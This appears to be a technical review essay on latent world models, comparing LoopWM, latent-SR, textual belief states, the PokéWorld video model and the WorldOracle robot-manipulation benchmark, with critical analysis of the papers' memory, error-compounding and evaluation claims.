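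Information can also pass between actions through the signal u, which contains the previous latent state. B adds this signal back at every pass. Ignoring normalization and the nonlinear part, a number with a retention factor of 0.99 keeps its value exactly if B restores 1 percent of the old value per pass. If B restores 2 percent, the number grows more than fourfold over twenty actions. The constraint on A therefore doesn't guarantee forgetting, and by itself it doesn't guarantee stability across actions. Normalizing u should keep the state from growing without bound, but the state can still be wrong.

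### Shrinking errors also shrinks facts

The conflict between stability and memory also arises outside looped models. Song and Cai show that the Lipschitz bound also applies to latent transitions, so a transition that shrinks differences between states keeps rollout error under control. But it shrinks the difference between "file exists" and "file deleted" at the same rate as an error.

Shrinking the differences between latent states can reduce a model's prediction error but worsen its memory. Suppose the two latent states start a distance of 1 apart, and each action adds an error of at most 0.01. If every action also shrinks differences to 92 percent of their previous size, then after twenty actions the states are about 0.2 apart and the error may reach about 0.1, which is enough to put a prediction halfway between them. Without shrinking, the error may reach 0.2, but the states are still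 1 apart and easy to distinguish.

*Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) concludes that stable recurrent models cannot have long-term memory. When a stable and an unstable model do equally well, either the task doesn't need such memory or the unstable model lacks it too. In *The Cost of Long Memory*, Song (2026) proves that if each step of a recurrent model multiplies differences between hidden states by at most ρ, where ρ is less than 1, the influence of an input fades at least as fast as powers of ρ. Accurately predicting something that depends on the distant past therefore forces ρ towards 1. In one of Song's experiments, the model left 0.0007 percent of the variance unexplained when the target's dependence on past inputs faded at the slowest rate the model allowed. When that dependence faded more slowly, the model left 4.5 percent unexplained, and a wider model did no better.

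A transition can escape this if it shrinks small differences and preserves large ones. Take a single number with a retention factor of only 0.5 and a simple nonlinear term:

z → 0.5·z + tanh(z)

Suppose each pass replaces z with 0.5z + tanh(z), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 and −1. If z starts at 1.915 or −1.915, it stays there, so its sign can record whether the file exists for any number of passes. An error of 0.1 in either value shrinks to about 0.06 in one pass and to about 0.001 in eight. LoopWM's nonlinear part could learn a switch like this, because the constraint applies only to A. Near zero, however, the update enlarges differences by half at every pass, and a transition that shrinks all differences everywhere can't contain a switch.

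It is unclear whether training finds such solutions. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, trained very small looped transformers to relay a symbol along a sequence, one position per pass. With eight passes, models with a retention factor of 0 learned the task as well as models with 0.5 in nine runs out of ten, so the nonlinear part could carry the symbol alone. But it had to hold the symbol for only one pass at a time, because the model received the input again at every pass. When the number of passes varied during training, as it does in LoopWM, models with a factor of 0.5 still learned the task, but models with 0.02 or 0 did no better than chance.

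Buehlmaier also measured how much one slow channel delays settling. With random weights and a factor of 0.5 in all 32 channels, the loop settled after 168 passes. Raising the factor to 0.99 in one channel increased that to 1,535 passes. That channel retains information longest and is also the closest to instability.

Another option is to exempt some memories from shrinking. *ε-WM* (2026) describes a world model that adapts after its environment changes and holds two of its memories fixed during a rollout. In a test 20 to 30 steps after a lasting change, the researchers made the slow state, one of these memories, decay by a factor of 0.95 per step, and the model's memory updates removed 21 percent of the model's error. The updates removed 13 percent at a factor of 0.8 and only 4 percent when both memories decayed. For comparison, eight passes at 0.99 amount to a factor of 0.92 per action.

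### Five actions in a text game

Lu and colleagues tested LoopWM on ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, and on the household game ALFWorld. The model receives five actions in a row and predicts the game's text after the last one. Exact match is the share of predictions that reproduce the text exactly, and token F1 measures how much the predicted words overlap with the actual text. All scores are percentages.

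| Model | ScienceWorld, exact match | ScienceWorld, token F1 | ALFWorld, exact match | ALFWorld, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopWM | 68.4 | 85.3 | 51.6 | 80.4 |
| claude-opus-4-6-max | 47.2 | 72.8 | 53.0 | 72.6 |
| gemini-3-flash-preview-thinking | 30.8 | 68.9 | 50.0 | 83.5 |
| qwen-3.5-flash | 10.0 | 46.9 | 26.0 | 67.3 |

LoopWM leads clearly on ScienceWorld and is about level with Claude and Gemini on ALFWorld. The Qwen score is uncertain because another table in the paper lists 33.4 percent for the same model at five actions on ScienceWorld. Some task types also seem to have very few test cases. Every score for freezing tasks is a multiple of 12.5 percent, as they would be with eight cases. LoopWM's exact match on those tasks is 87.5 percent after three actions and 25 percent after five.

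LoopWM was trained for this task and the other three are general-purpose models, so the comparison is hard to interpret. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls the gap between prompted and fine-tuned models one of the field's most consistent findings. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an ordinary language model with seven billion weights on recorded sessions. It predicted the next reply exactly in 98.6 percent of cases in ScienceWorld and 99.9 percent in ALFWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples in its prompt, scored 73.1 and 77.0 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with LoopWM's, because this test covered one step at a time and gave the model the true history and a full description of the starting state. But they show that a trained model can beat a prompted one by more than 20 points without looping or deferred decoding.

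The results show that a model with a billion weights can learn to predict five actions ahead in these games. They don't establish the hundredfold reduction in parameters that Lu and colleagues claim, because that would require comparison with a trained model without loops. Prairie and colleagues ran that kind of comparison for language modelling, and their looped model reached up to 87.5 percent of the quality of an ordinary transformer twice its size.

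### No test of deferral itself

The paper doesn't compare LoopWM with a version trained to decode at every step, so it doesn't isolate the effect of deferred decoding. Many of its tables are titled "The effect of deferred decoding", but they compare LoopWM with Gemini or Qwen, or list one model's scores by number of actions. In one table, LoopWM's exact-match score after a single action is 73 percent higher than Gemini's in relative terms. Deferral can't explain that lead, because with one action there are no intermediate steps to leave undecoded.

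Lu and colleagues conclude that deferred decoding tends to help more as rollouts get longer. LoopWM's lead over Gemini grows to 114 percent at five actions, but its lead over Qwen shrinks from 144 to 105 percent. LoopWM's own exact match hardly changes, from 67.2 percent at one action to 68.4 at five. This suggests that errors compound little over a short horizon, although the test doesn't rule out that later observations are easier to predict. Five actions are also too few to reveal much forgetting, since 40 passes at a retention factor of 0.99 still leave 67 percent. The paper reports no separate score for cases in which the final reply depends on a hidden event.

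A proper ablation would train two copies of LoopWM on the same data, one with a decoding loss at every step. It could also vary the retention factors and the distance between an event and its consequence. Wang, Gao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ScienceWorld between step-by-step and direct prediction, using the same underlying language model and training data for both. Lu and colleagues don't report the number of passes, the maximum K or the training data, and they say they deliberately disclosed only some details in their paper.

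### Checking a rollout that produces no observations

Per-step decoding lets a person see where a prediction went wrong. With deferred decoding, an error in any of the K transitions could cause a bad final observation, and the final observation could also be correct despite a mistake that didn't matter this time. For safety-critical uses, Lu and colleagues propose a monitoring mode that applies the small network g to any intermediate latent state, giving a compact summary without running the full decoder.

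Training pulls g's output towards the encoding of the real observation, so at best the summary describes what the agent would have observed at that step. Right after the script runs, the correct summary is the same whether or not the file exists, even if the latent state contains the deletion. The full decoder has the same limitation at that point. A network trained on the simulator's true state could find the deletion, but it needs labels. A latent state written as text could include the deletion explicitly.

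LoopWM's own parts allow a more direct check. A person can copy the latent state after the script, apply a "read the file" action to the copy and decode the result. An error message means the latent state still reflects the deletion. The check takes one extra transition and one decoding, and it covers only the events that someone thinks to test.

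## Text environments: predicting a sequence of state changes

Checking whether LoopWM's latent state still records a deletion requires an extra action and a decoding step, whereas a person can read a latent state written as text. Wang, Gao and colleagues built a world model with a text latent state, called latent-SR (SR for structured reasoning). They compared it with step-by-step and direct prediction, using the same recorded sessions and the same small language model for every design. Latent-SR was the most accurate at ten steps in all three text environments, but simpler designs matched or beat it at one step in two of them.

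### One edit for each action

A language model first reads the whole history and writes the latent state, which is a list of named entries. In the terminal session, two of these might be "setting: on" and "report.txt: exists". The same model then receives this state and the complete list of planned actions, and writes one small edit per action in a single pass. The edit for the script would change the second entry to "deleted", and an unrelated command would get an empty edit. An ordinary program applies the edits in order. Finally, the language model turns the resulting state and the last action into an observation, which would be an error message if the last action reads the file:

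z₀ = E(h)

Δ₁, …, Δ_K = f(z₀, a₀, …, a_{K−1})

z_K = Apply(z₀, Δ₁, …, Δ_K)

ô_K = D(z_K, a_{K−1})

Here h is the history and Δ_k is the edit for the k-th action. When the model is used, it decodes only the last state, so this is another case of deferred decoding.

When a model predicts only edits to the state, the program carries every unchanged entry forward without error. A model that rewrites the complete state after each action has to copy those entries itself. With 30 entries and ten actions, that makes 300 copies. If each copy succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, all of them succeed in 74 percent of cases. With Qwen3-4B, the small model used throughout, edits scored 55.6 out of 100 for factual accuracy on 500 examples from ScienceWorld, and rewritten states scored 49.9. With GPT-5.2, the scores were 62.5 and 59.7.

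Predicting only the changes is not always more accurate than predicting the full state. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, had GPT-4 predict single steps in 31 small text games, either as a complete state or as a list of differences. With human-written rules, predicting differences raised accuracy from 63.5 to 73.9 percent on steps where nothing changed, but lowered it from 59.9 to 51.6 percent on steps where something did. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* concludes that predicting changes helps mainly where observations are long and repetitive, such as web pages. It also cites a finding that plain-language descriptions of changes lose accuracy fastest as the horizon grows. In latent-SR, a program merges each change into a full state, which may be why its predictions stay more accurate.

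GPT-4 was also much worse at predicting changes that the environment makes by itself, such as a cup filling under a running tap. It predicted at most 49.7 percent of these correctly, compared with 77.1 percent of the changes that an action causes directly. Latent-SR could have the same weakness, because each edit in ScienceWorld covers the direct results of its action and may leave out changes such as a pot continuing to heat while the agent does something else.

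A wrong edit can still make later states wrong. The language model writes the edits in order, so a mistake in the third can affect the sixth, and the program applies them all. Unlike in a rollout, the starting state and all the actions stay in the model's input throughout, and the model never receives a state that the program has rebuilt.

### Recursive and direct, with and without a state

Comparing four designs helps to separate the effects. Two predict from the raw history. The recursive one predicts the next observation, appends it to the history and repeats, as most language models that simulate environments do. (The ones Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned stayed 91 percent consistent with the real game over whole ScienceWorld sessions.) The direct one reads the history and the list of actions and predicts only the last observation. The other two designs first write out the state as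 text. One then updates that state with a separate call for each action, and the other predicts the final state in one call.

All five designs use Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion weights. The two history-based designs were trained only by ordinary supervised learning on the recorded sessions, whereas latent-SR also learned from a stronger model and through reinforcement learning. Any lead latent-SR has over them therefore combines the effects of the state, the edits and the extra training.

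### Training without reference states

The recordings contain actions and observations but no latent states, so there is no correct state to imitate. Wang, Gao and colleagues started with *distillation*, in which a small model learns to reproduce the output of a stronger one. GPT-5.2 generated examples that each contained an encoded state, edits and a final observation. The researchers kept only the examples in which the predicted observation was close enough to the real one and the states and edits had the right format. They removed GPT-5.2's free-form reasoning and trained the small model to write the rest.

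The model was then trained by reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). During this training, it writes several candidate states for one history, several edit lists for each state, and a decoded observation for each list. Suppose two edit lists written from state A lead to final scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two written from state B lead to 0.5 and 0.3. Each state's score is the average of the scores it led to, so A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.4. Training makes states like A more likely and states like B less likely, without anyone having to identify what was wrong with B. It also makes the better edit list under each state more likely.

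The reward has three parts, and an output in the wrong format earns nothing:

reward = format · (α₁ · final accuracy + α₂ · gain + α₃ · intermediate accuracy)

The first part scores the final observation. The gain compares that score with the score of a prediction made from the raw history. If the state leads to a score of 0.9 and the history to 0.7, the gain is 0.2 before scaling. If the history instead leads to 0.95, the gain is zero. This term therefore favors states that lead to better predictions than the raw history does.

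For the last part, the program rebuilds the state after each action, the model decodes it into an observation, and the score is the average match between these observations and the ones recorded at the same steps. Unlike LoopWM, the model therefore decodes intermediate states in training, but neither the states nor the decoded observations become inputs to later predictions.

The intermediate scores can reveal a wrong entry about the deleted file only if a consequence of the deletion, such as a changed directory listing, appears within the window. LoopWM's consistency loss has the same limitation.

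### Scores at one step and at ten

Besides ScienceWorld, the experiments use seven classic text adventures from the Jericho collection and a simulated company from *CEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent runs a business for 500 days. Each step in the simulated company is one week, and the agent sets the company's price, capacity and two kinds of spending.

The test set uses the same target observations for every prediction horizon. For the observation at step 30, a one-step prediction starts from the history up to step 29, and a ten-step prediction starts from the history up to step 20. Differences between horizons therefore can't come from differences in how hard the targets are.

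For ScienceWorld, a parser extracts the facts from the predicted and the real text. The F1 score then combines the share of predicted facts that are right with the share of real facts that the model predicted. For the company, the score is 100 minus the average percentage error on cash, individual subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues, with each error capped at 100 percent. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

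| Design | ScienceWorld, fact F1 at 1 / 5 / 10 steps | CEO-Bench, score at 1 / 5 / 10 steps | Jericho, BLEU at 1 / 10 / 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, recursive | 94.5 / 84.7 / 73.7 | 92.5 / 84.3 / 70.3 | 38.0 / 20.3 / 15.1 |
| History, direct | 97.0 / 91.2 / 79.6 | 89.0 / 82.7 / 74.8 | 31.3 / 21.3 / 20.2 |
| State, recursive | 93.3 / 88.6 / 85.4 | 92.2 / 82.8 / 72.2 | 24.7 / 23.6 / 23.1 |
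| State, direct | 91.5 / 88.2 / 87.8 | 92.3 / 83.3 / 78.5 | 22.4 / 21.7 / 22.0 |
| State, edits (latent-SR) | 96.4 / 92.5 / 89.4 | 93.8 / 88.1 / 81.7 | 25.5 / 24.2 / 24.2 |

On ScienceWorld at ten steps, latent-SR scores almost 10 points more than direct prediction from the history and almost 16 more than recursive prediction from it. At one and three steps, direct prediction from the history is ahead on this measure. Lu and colleagues counted exact matches for their five-action result on the same game, so it isn't comparable.

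On Jericho, recursive prediction from the history does best by a wide margin at one step and narrowly at five, but latent-SR does better from ten steps on. The error in the predicted game score follows the same pattern. At one step it is 0.2 points for the recursive history model and 1.3 for latent-SR, and at 20 steps it is 4.7 and 2.2. The paper highlights an error reduction of nearly 30 percent for latent-SR on Jericho at ten steps, but that is relative to direct prediction from the history. Relative to the recursive history model, the reduction is 12 percent.

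Small score differences call for caution. At a horizon of one, the two history-based models do the same task with the same input, yet their scores differ by 2.5 points on ScienceWorld and 3.4 on CEO-Bench, with a different model ahead on each. Only the mix of training examples can explain these gaps.

The table also suggests that models fail for different reasons in different environments. On ScienceWorld at ten steps, even a recursive model with a state beats direct prediction from the history, so having a state seems to matter more there than avoiding recursion. On CEO-Bench, avoiding recursion seems to matter more. This may be because a company report lists most of the relevant numbers every week, whereas a ScienceWorld reply may mention only a single door. This reading is tentative because the state-based models had the extra training.

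### Where the gain comes from

Comparisons with matched training are more informative. On CEO-Bench, after distillation and reinforcement learning for final accuracy alone, the edit-based model averages 84.9 over the horizons and the recursive state-based model 81.8, a gap of 3.1 points. After distillation alone, the gap is 2.3 points for these two models and 0.8 for the two history-based models. More training therefore didn't close the gap between recursive and single-pass prediction.

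The comparison with the state-based direct model is closer. On ScienceWorld, with the same rewards for both, the edit-based model leads by 4.3 points at one step but by only 0.1 at ten. On CEO-Bench, it still leads by 2.5 points at ten steps. Edits help most at short horizons on ScienceWorld and at all horizons on CEO-Bench. Their advantage grows with the horizon mainly over models that read the raw history. Direct prediction also did well at long horizons on the simulated robots, where a single observation held the whole state.

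On CEO-Bench, distillation alone gives an average score of 83.5. Reinforcement learning for final accuracy raises it to 84.9, the reward for gain to 86.6, and the reward for intermediate states to 87.4. Reinforcement learning without distillation averages 61.1. That model scores 92.0 at one step, about as well as the others, but 29.0 at ten, so the problem would barely show in a one-step test.

Wang, Gao and colleagues did not train a history-based model with the same reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell how much of the ten-point lead on ScienceWorld comes from the state itself.

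### A false fact in the state

To see how an error spreads, the researchers wrote a false entry into the starting state of each of 67 test companies, recording an extra loss of $5,000 a week for outside reasons. They kept the planned actions the same and measured the damage as the resulting drop in the CEO-Bench score.

The recursive state-based model lost 11.1 points on average over horizons of one to ten weeks. The edit-based model lost 5.4 points after distillation and 1.7 after full training. A false entry about server delays, which is unrelated to the four scored numbers, barely changed any of them.

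This fits the idea that recursion preserves an error, because every call receives a state that still contains the false entry. But much of the difference comes from how strongly each model reacts to the entry in a single call. At a horizon of one week, before any feedback, the recursive model already lost 8.0 points, against 3.0 for the fully trained model. At longer horizons, the recursive model's loss varied between 8 and 14 points without growing steadily.

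Low damage can also be a bad sign, because a model that ignores entries in its state may also ignore a hidden event that it recorded correctly. A company with $811,000 in cash, like one that the paper describes, would lose about 6 percent of it if the false entry were true for ten weeks. That would lower the score by about 0.15 points after one week and 1.5 after ten, so the damage would grow slightly each week for a model that took the entry at face value. The damage for latent-SR instead fell from 3.0 points at one week to 0.1 at ten, where its predictions were nearly the same as without the entry. Planting a true fact that the history doesn't reveal would test whether the model ignores correct entries too.

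Language models sometimes override the state given in the prompt. *EnvSimBench* (2026) describes a case in which the prompt listed a task as in progress and the simulated action was to complete it. DeepSeek-V3.2 returned a message that the task was already complete and left the task's status unchanged.

### Changing only the actions

A model can score well on recorded sessions while making little use of the actions, because most companies carry on much as before. A separate test continued each of 60 companies in three ways: spending heavily to grow, cutting costs, or with no special instruction. The model received the shared history and the actions from one continuation, and predicted its outcome.

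The measure is how much closer the prediction is to its own outcome than to the other two. Some of that closeness arises just from how the outcomes happen to lie, so the score subtracts the same figure for Chronos-2, a forecasting model that received no actions. On a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1, latent-SR scored +0.024. The recursive and direct history-based models scored −0.040 and −0.036, worse than Chronos-2, which couldn't tell the three futures apart. All three results were significant in statistical tests that treated each company as one observation.

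In one company, heavy spending reduced cash from $811,000 to $250,000 in ten weeks, while latent-SR predicted $595,000 and Chronos-2 predicted $850,000. For the two calmer continuations, latent-SR was within $2,000 of the actual figure. A planner using latent-SR would have correctly ranked the three plans by cash but badly underestimated the cost of growth.

The effect depends on rewarding intermediate states during training. Before that reward was added, every version of latent-SR scored zero, including those that already did well on ordinary accuracy. This makes sense if a final score alone gives a weak signal about which action caused what. A second test, which gave latent-SR the actions from the wrong continuation, had a consistent result, but the right actions improved the score by only about half a point out of 100 and made no difference for many companies. This resembles a milder form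 of Zhou and Zhang's counterfactual collapse, in which different pushes led to nearly identical latent states. The test did not include the recursive state-based model, so it can't show that edits were necessary.

### What the state preserved

In one ScienceWorld example, the agent is in the kitchen at the last observation in the history. The next eight actions include a move to the hallway and end with looking around, but the model receives no observations from those steps. Direct prediction from the history describes the kitchen, with its chair and counter, while latent-SR describes the hallway and scores 100.

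In a Jericho game, the agent opens a cedarwood box and finds a book of spells inside. The prediction starts nine steps later, and after 15 more actions the agent takes the book. latent-SR predicts the reply "Taken." Direct prediction from the history gives a message that no such thing is there.

In a company that lost nearly all its customers, individual subscribers fell from 1,574 to 3 in five weeks. Direct prediction repeated the old figure and latent-SR predicted 0. By the scoring formula, that is 50 points for the first and 99 for the second. (The scores printed beside several of these company examples don't match the formula. One prediction listed at 91.6 should get about 73.)

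In these cases, the model had to update or preserve a fact without any observation to help, as it must for hidden events in a rollout. They differ somewhat from the silent deletion, because the move to the hallway would have shown in the next observation, had the model received it, and the box opened in plain sight. The state could also be partly wrong, as in another Jericho example where latent-SR described the right room but gave a game score of 15 instead of 10.

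The researchers picked these examples, but wider comparisons are consistent with them. On ScienceWorld stretches that included a change of room, latent-SR beat direct prediction from the history by an average of 9.2 points of fact F1. On Jericho, it led by an average of 8.4 BLEU points where the target text shared little with anything in the history, so that copying an old reply couldn't work.

### Textual belief states

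latent-SR's decoder receives the state and never the history. *Textual Belief States for World Models*, an earlier paper that shares four authors with the latent-SR study, gives the reason for this rule, which it calls *strict mediation*. Suppose that two histories lead to the same state but different next observations. A decoder that receives only the state must be wrong about at least one of them, so accurate predictions prove that the state keeps such histories apart. A leaky design, whose decoder can also read the history, offers no such proof.

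The guarantee covers only the next observation, so a state that omits the setting passes the test until the script has run. After that, the state must contain the deletion, but the transition can't derive it from a previous state that lacks the setting. The paper notes that the guarantee extends to longer horizons if the transition is also accurate, which is the same argument as for NextLat.

In its version for imperfect models, the information missing from the state is at most the model's average prediction error, measured in bits. But forgetting the setting adds only 0.0023 bits per step to that error in the terminal session, so the bound can't rule out that a model has forgotten it unless the model's average error is below that amount.

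The experiments compare a stateless model, a leaky model and a strict one. Training follows latent-SR, except that it rewards only single-step predictions and the transition rewrites the state for each action. On ScienceWorld, with a four-billion-weight model, the strict version has an observation F1 of 78.8 at one step and the stateless one 79.3. At nine steps, the strict version scores 77.5, the leaky one 67.8 and the stateless one 65.4. With a half-billion-weight model, the strict version's lead at nine steps is within the margin of error. One-step training can therefore produce a state that supports long rollouts, at least when the model is large enough.

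The paper also scores how well each model's states match the game's true state. At nine steps, the strict model scores 41.8 and the leaky model 21.8. However, the comparison uses only the true facts needed for the next observation, so a correct entry about a deleted file would count as an error whenever that observation doesn't mention the file.

One of the training rewards has a similar bias. It is computed by removing each fact from a state in turn and decoding the next observation without it, and it favors states in which most removals make the prediction worse. This discourages keeping facts that matter only later. The researchers acknowledge the risk, give this reward a small weight and introduce it late in training. It did no visible harm on TextWorld, a set of cooking games, where it made the states about a fifth shorter relative to the history and slightly improved predictions at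 nine steps.

### Facts that never reach the state

Under strict mediation, whatever the encoder leaves out is "irrecoverable", as the same paper notes. If the encoder omits the deleted file, for example, no later edit can bring the information back. In latent-SR, the encoder also writes the state before it receives the planned actions, so it can't select the facts that a particular plan will need. It does read the full history each time, so it doesn't have to carry a fact through hundreds of updates as a recurrent model must.

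The Jericho scores suggest that such losses are common. The observation text includes the current game score, and the history-based models predict the next score to within about 0.2 points. The state-based models are off by 1.3 to 2.6 points after a single step, before error can compound.

A larger state would not necessarily help. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent must remember by grouping all possible histories that call for the same responses from then on. The minimum memory in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups. If the agent can only read the file, the terminal session has two groups once the script has run, one with the file and one without, so the agent needs just one bit, and the hard part is choosing which bit to keep.

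Their experiments with language-model agents show how much the choice matters. In one task, agents had to recall stored results, some of which were no longer available to them. Accuracy on the affected steps was 100 percent when the missing result was restored, 11.3 percent when nothing was added, and 0 percent when an irrelevant value of the same length was added instead. In another task, the memory had room for all 16 results that might still matter. Agents got 93 percent of the steps right when the memory kept exactly those 16, and 41 percent when it discarded the least recently used results.

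One remedy is to keep the raw record as well as the written state. In Trace2Env, a simulator that Long and colleagues built from recorded sessions, the model can look up every earlier action and reply of the current session in addition to the state. If the state has no entry for something, the simulator treats it as unknown rather than absent. The model can then recover a file omitted from the state if it looks up the right part of the record. But a model that can consult the record is leaky in the sense above, so its correct reply to the read no longer shows that the state contained the deletion.

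## Large video models: hours of Pokémon and missed grasps

Trace2Env can look up any earlier reply because the text of a session is short. A model that generates video has far more to store, since an hour of a video game at 60 frames per second is 216,000 images. In *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models*, Po, Nitzan and colleagues (2025) attribute the weak long-term memory of video models to the amount of computation attention requires over such long sequences.

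*Addressable Memory for Video World Models* describes models that store earlier frames but can't retrieve them. A transformer marks each frame with its position in time, and an old frame can be further back than any the model retrieved in training. Changing how the model stores and finds old frames, without retraining it, improved recall by 19.5 percent on a test that returns to places seen earlier.

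### Two things to remember in Pokémon Emerald

In *PokéWorld*, Hwang, Shin and Park (2026) trained a video model on Pokémon Emerald, a role-playing game that takes many hours to finish. The model generates the next frames in response to the player's button presses, without a game engine or emulator. A person can play from the start to the first badge, an early milestone.

Near the start, the player picks one of three Pokémon as a partner. The choice is visible when the player makes it, but the partner may then stay off the screen until a battle or a menu brings it back. *ASH* (2026), which uses the same game to test agents, notes that the choice may decide a battle dozens of hours later. The choice resembles the setting in the terminal session, which appears once, in the opening line. Story triggers are closer to the deleted file. Talking to a character may change only the dialogue on the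 screen, yet decide whether an event happens elsewhere much later.

By a rough calculation, next-frame training barely rewards remembering the partner. If the three possible partners are equally likely and the partner reappears after 20 minutes, forgetting it adds log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to the loss over 72,000 frames. That is about 0.00002 bits per frame, roughly a hundredth of the corresponding figure for forgetting the setting in the terminal session. As with the directory listing in that session, teacher forcing tests this memory only once, when the partner first reappears.

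### PokéLogic

To measure these failures, Hwang and colleagues built a benchmark called PokéLogic from recorded play annotated with *program state*, the variables the running game keeps in memory. The annotations give the true answers to questions that can't be settled from the current frame, such as which partner the player chose an hour ago.

PokéLogic tests input effects, persistence, and history-dependent events. The last few frames contain most of what a model needs to show the right response to a button. Persistence requires things to stay as they were. For history-dependent events, the model has to remember the partner and start a story event only if earlier play calls for it. A model could generate smooth, convincing video and still fail at this, because a road looks equally plausible with or without a character on it.

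### Three stages of training

The first stage trains on clips a few seconds long. These can teach the model what the game looks like and how it responds to button presses, but they rarely contain both a choice and its long-term consequence.

The second, *stateful training*, addresses memory. The model processes whole playthroughs and carries its internal state forward, so when a battle begins, the state has passed through everything since the partner was chosen. Training can therefore teach the model to remember that choice. In short-clip training, if the choice lay outside the clip, the model could only guess the partner, however good its memory.

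The third stage, *paired rollout training*, trains the model to use its memory. The model continues from its own frames after two histories that require different outcomes. For example, two players reach the same road, where a character should appear for only one of them. The road looks the same in both cases, so a model that relies on the latest frames must be wrong at least once. Zhou and Zhang's contrastive loss separates the latent states of such futures, whereas paired rollout training requires the model to show different events on the screen.

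Having the model continue from its own frames probably matters for the same reason as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph puzzle, where only the first step was hard. In a recording, every frame after the character appears shows the character, so the model only has to continue the scene. In its own rollout, the model has to make the character appear, and if it doesn't, the frames that follow are wrong too.

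A model can keep information without using it, as in the taxi experiment, so a video model might retain a record of a conversation and still generate the usual empty road.

### What the training changed

Hwang and colleagues ran the model on its own frames, starting from recorded histories. They compared it with a model of the same architecture given the same amount of standard training on the same data.

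| Test | Standard training | Three-stage training |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the partner | 31% | 91% |
| History score (story events) | 1% | 86% |

The 31 percent score is about what guessing among three partners would give. The history score of 1 percent is lower than a coin toss should get when predicting whether an event happens. It would fit a scoring rule that counts a pair only when both outcomes are right, because a model that does the same thing after both histories would then score zero.

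The matched comparison rules out a larger network or more data as the source of the gain. But it compares the whole recipe with standard training, so these four numbers don't show how much each stage contributed.

The remaining errors matter over a long game. The model gets the partner wrong in about one test in eleven, and the history score falls short by 14 points. If each story event came out right 86 percent of the time, independently of the others, a playthrough with ten such events would get all of them right only 22 percent of the time. If each event opens the way to the next, a single failure could leave the player stuck.

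The tests also start from recorded play, so the model gets the facts it has to recall from true frames. When a person plays from the beginning, the history consists of generated frames. If the model once shows the wrong partner in a battle, the history then contains two conflicting versions, and either could appear in later battles. *Learning World Models for Interactive Video Generation* treats compounding error and insufficient memory as the two main problems of such models, and argues that compounding error can't be eliminated when a model generates video from its own earlier output. The 91 percent recall after a true history is therefore probably optimistic for hours of free play.

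This model has to decode its frames because a person is playing, and in paired training it also continues from those frames. The partner persists because the state carries it alongside the frames, so a model can retain a hidden fact over a long stretch of play without deferred decoding. LoopWM skips the intermediate observations, but it has not yet been shown to retain anything for longer than five actions.

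### Seven models and a piece of fruit

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video world models against recordings of real manipulation. In one recording, a robot's gripper closes but misses a piece of fruit. Given the same first image and actions, a model generated a video in which the gripper lifts the fruit.

The benchmark has 335 recordings of two kinds of robot, the AgiBot G2 and YAM, and of human hands. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts in a row, of which about 40 percent fail. The total includes 60 shorter recordings in which a trained policy controls the robot. Each model receives the starting image and the complete list of actions, then generates the whole video with no further real images.

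Duan and colleagues compare the last frame of each attempt with the real last frame. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, writes short statements about the real frame, such as "The banana is on the table", and then judges whether each is true of the generated frame. The outcome score is the share judged true. A position score measures how close the arms and objects are to their true places in the image, and an appearance score compares how they look. The overall score is the average of the three. When 119 people chose between pairs of videos, their preferences agreed with the scores in 88 to 93 percent of comparisons.

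The table gives the results for the AgiBot G2 under human control. Each cell shows two scores out of 100, first for the first 30 seconds and then for the whole recording.

| Model | Outcome | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 / 60.3 | 81.4 / 73.5 | 73.9 / 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 / 33.4 | 67.4 / 25.3 | 54.0 / 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 / 38.0 | 54.0 / 18.1 | 50.6 / 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 / 38.3 | 57.1 / 29.4 | 49.6 / 30.4 |
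| IRASim | 55.6 / 42.1 | 54.0 / 37.6 | 49.2 / 35.0 |

Cosmos 3 ranks second over the first 30 seconds and last over the whole recording. The second figure in each cell includes the first 30 seconds, so the later video alone scores lower than that figure. Cosmos 3 averages 67.4 on position in the first 30 seconds and 25.3 over the full two minutes, so it must average about 11 over the last 90 seconds.

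GE-Sim 2.0 does best by a wide margin. It receives maps that mark the robot's pose in the image, which may explain why it follows the arm so well. Its training data also included an earlier AgiBot robot that looks much like this one. On YAM, its lead over the next model in the first 30 seconds shrinks from about 20 points to about 7. Duan and colleagues caution that the models differ in too many ways to credit any one feature.

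### Drift, separated from lost outcomes

The actions determine where the robot's arm goes, so a model needs no memory of hidden events to draw the arm in the right place. In the first 30 seconds, most models do this fairly well but do much worse on the objects. Cosmos 3 scores 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim scores 78.8 and 29.1. Every model shows this gap on both robots and on human hands.

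Over the whole recording, the models also misplace the arm. The position score is the average of the arm's and the objects' scores, so Cosmos 3's total of 25.3 means its arm score is at most about 51, even if the objects score zero. For DreamDojo the limit is about 36. The models have every action from the start, so a lost outcome can't explain the misplaced arm. This part of the decline looks like ordinary compounding error.

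GE-Sim 2.0 shows the opposite pattern. Its score for the arm's position across all three cameras barely falls, from 97.5 to 97.0, while its outcome score drops by 12 points. Its remaining problem is predicting what happens to the objects. If the model lifts a fruit that the real gripper missed and puts it in a basket, the fruit stays in the wrong place in every later attempt unless a later action moves it back.

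However, the outcome score is hard to read as a share of correct attempts. Many statements concern objects that nobody touched, and a model gets credit for leaving them alone. The judge is also instructed to treat a drawer as closed without strong evidence that it is open, and a cup as empty unless the water is especially obvious. This may partly explain why JointControlVideo, which Duan and colleagues tested on human hands, kept an outcome score of about 56 over the whole recording while its position score fell from 57 to 24.

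### A bias towards success

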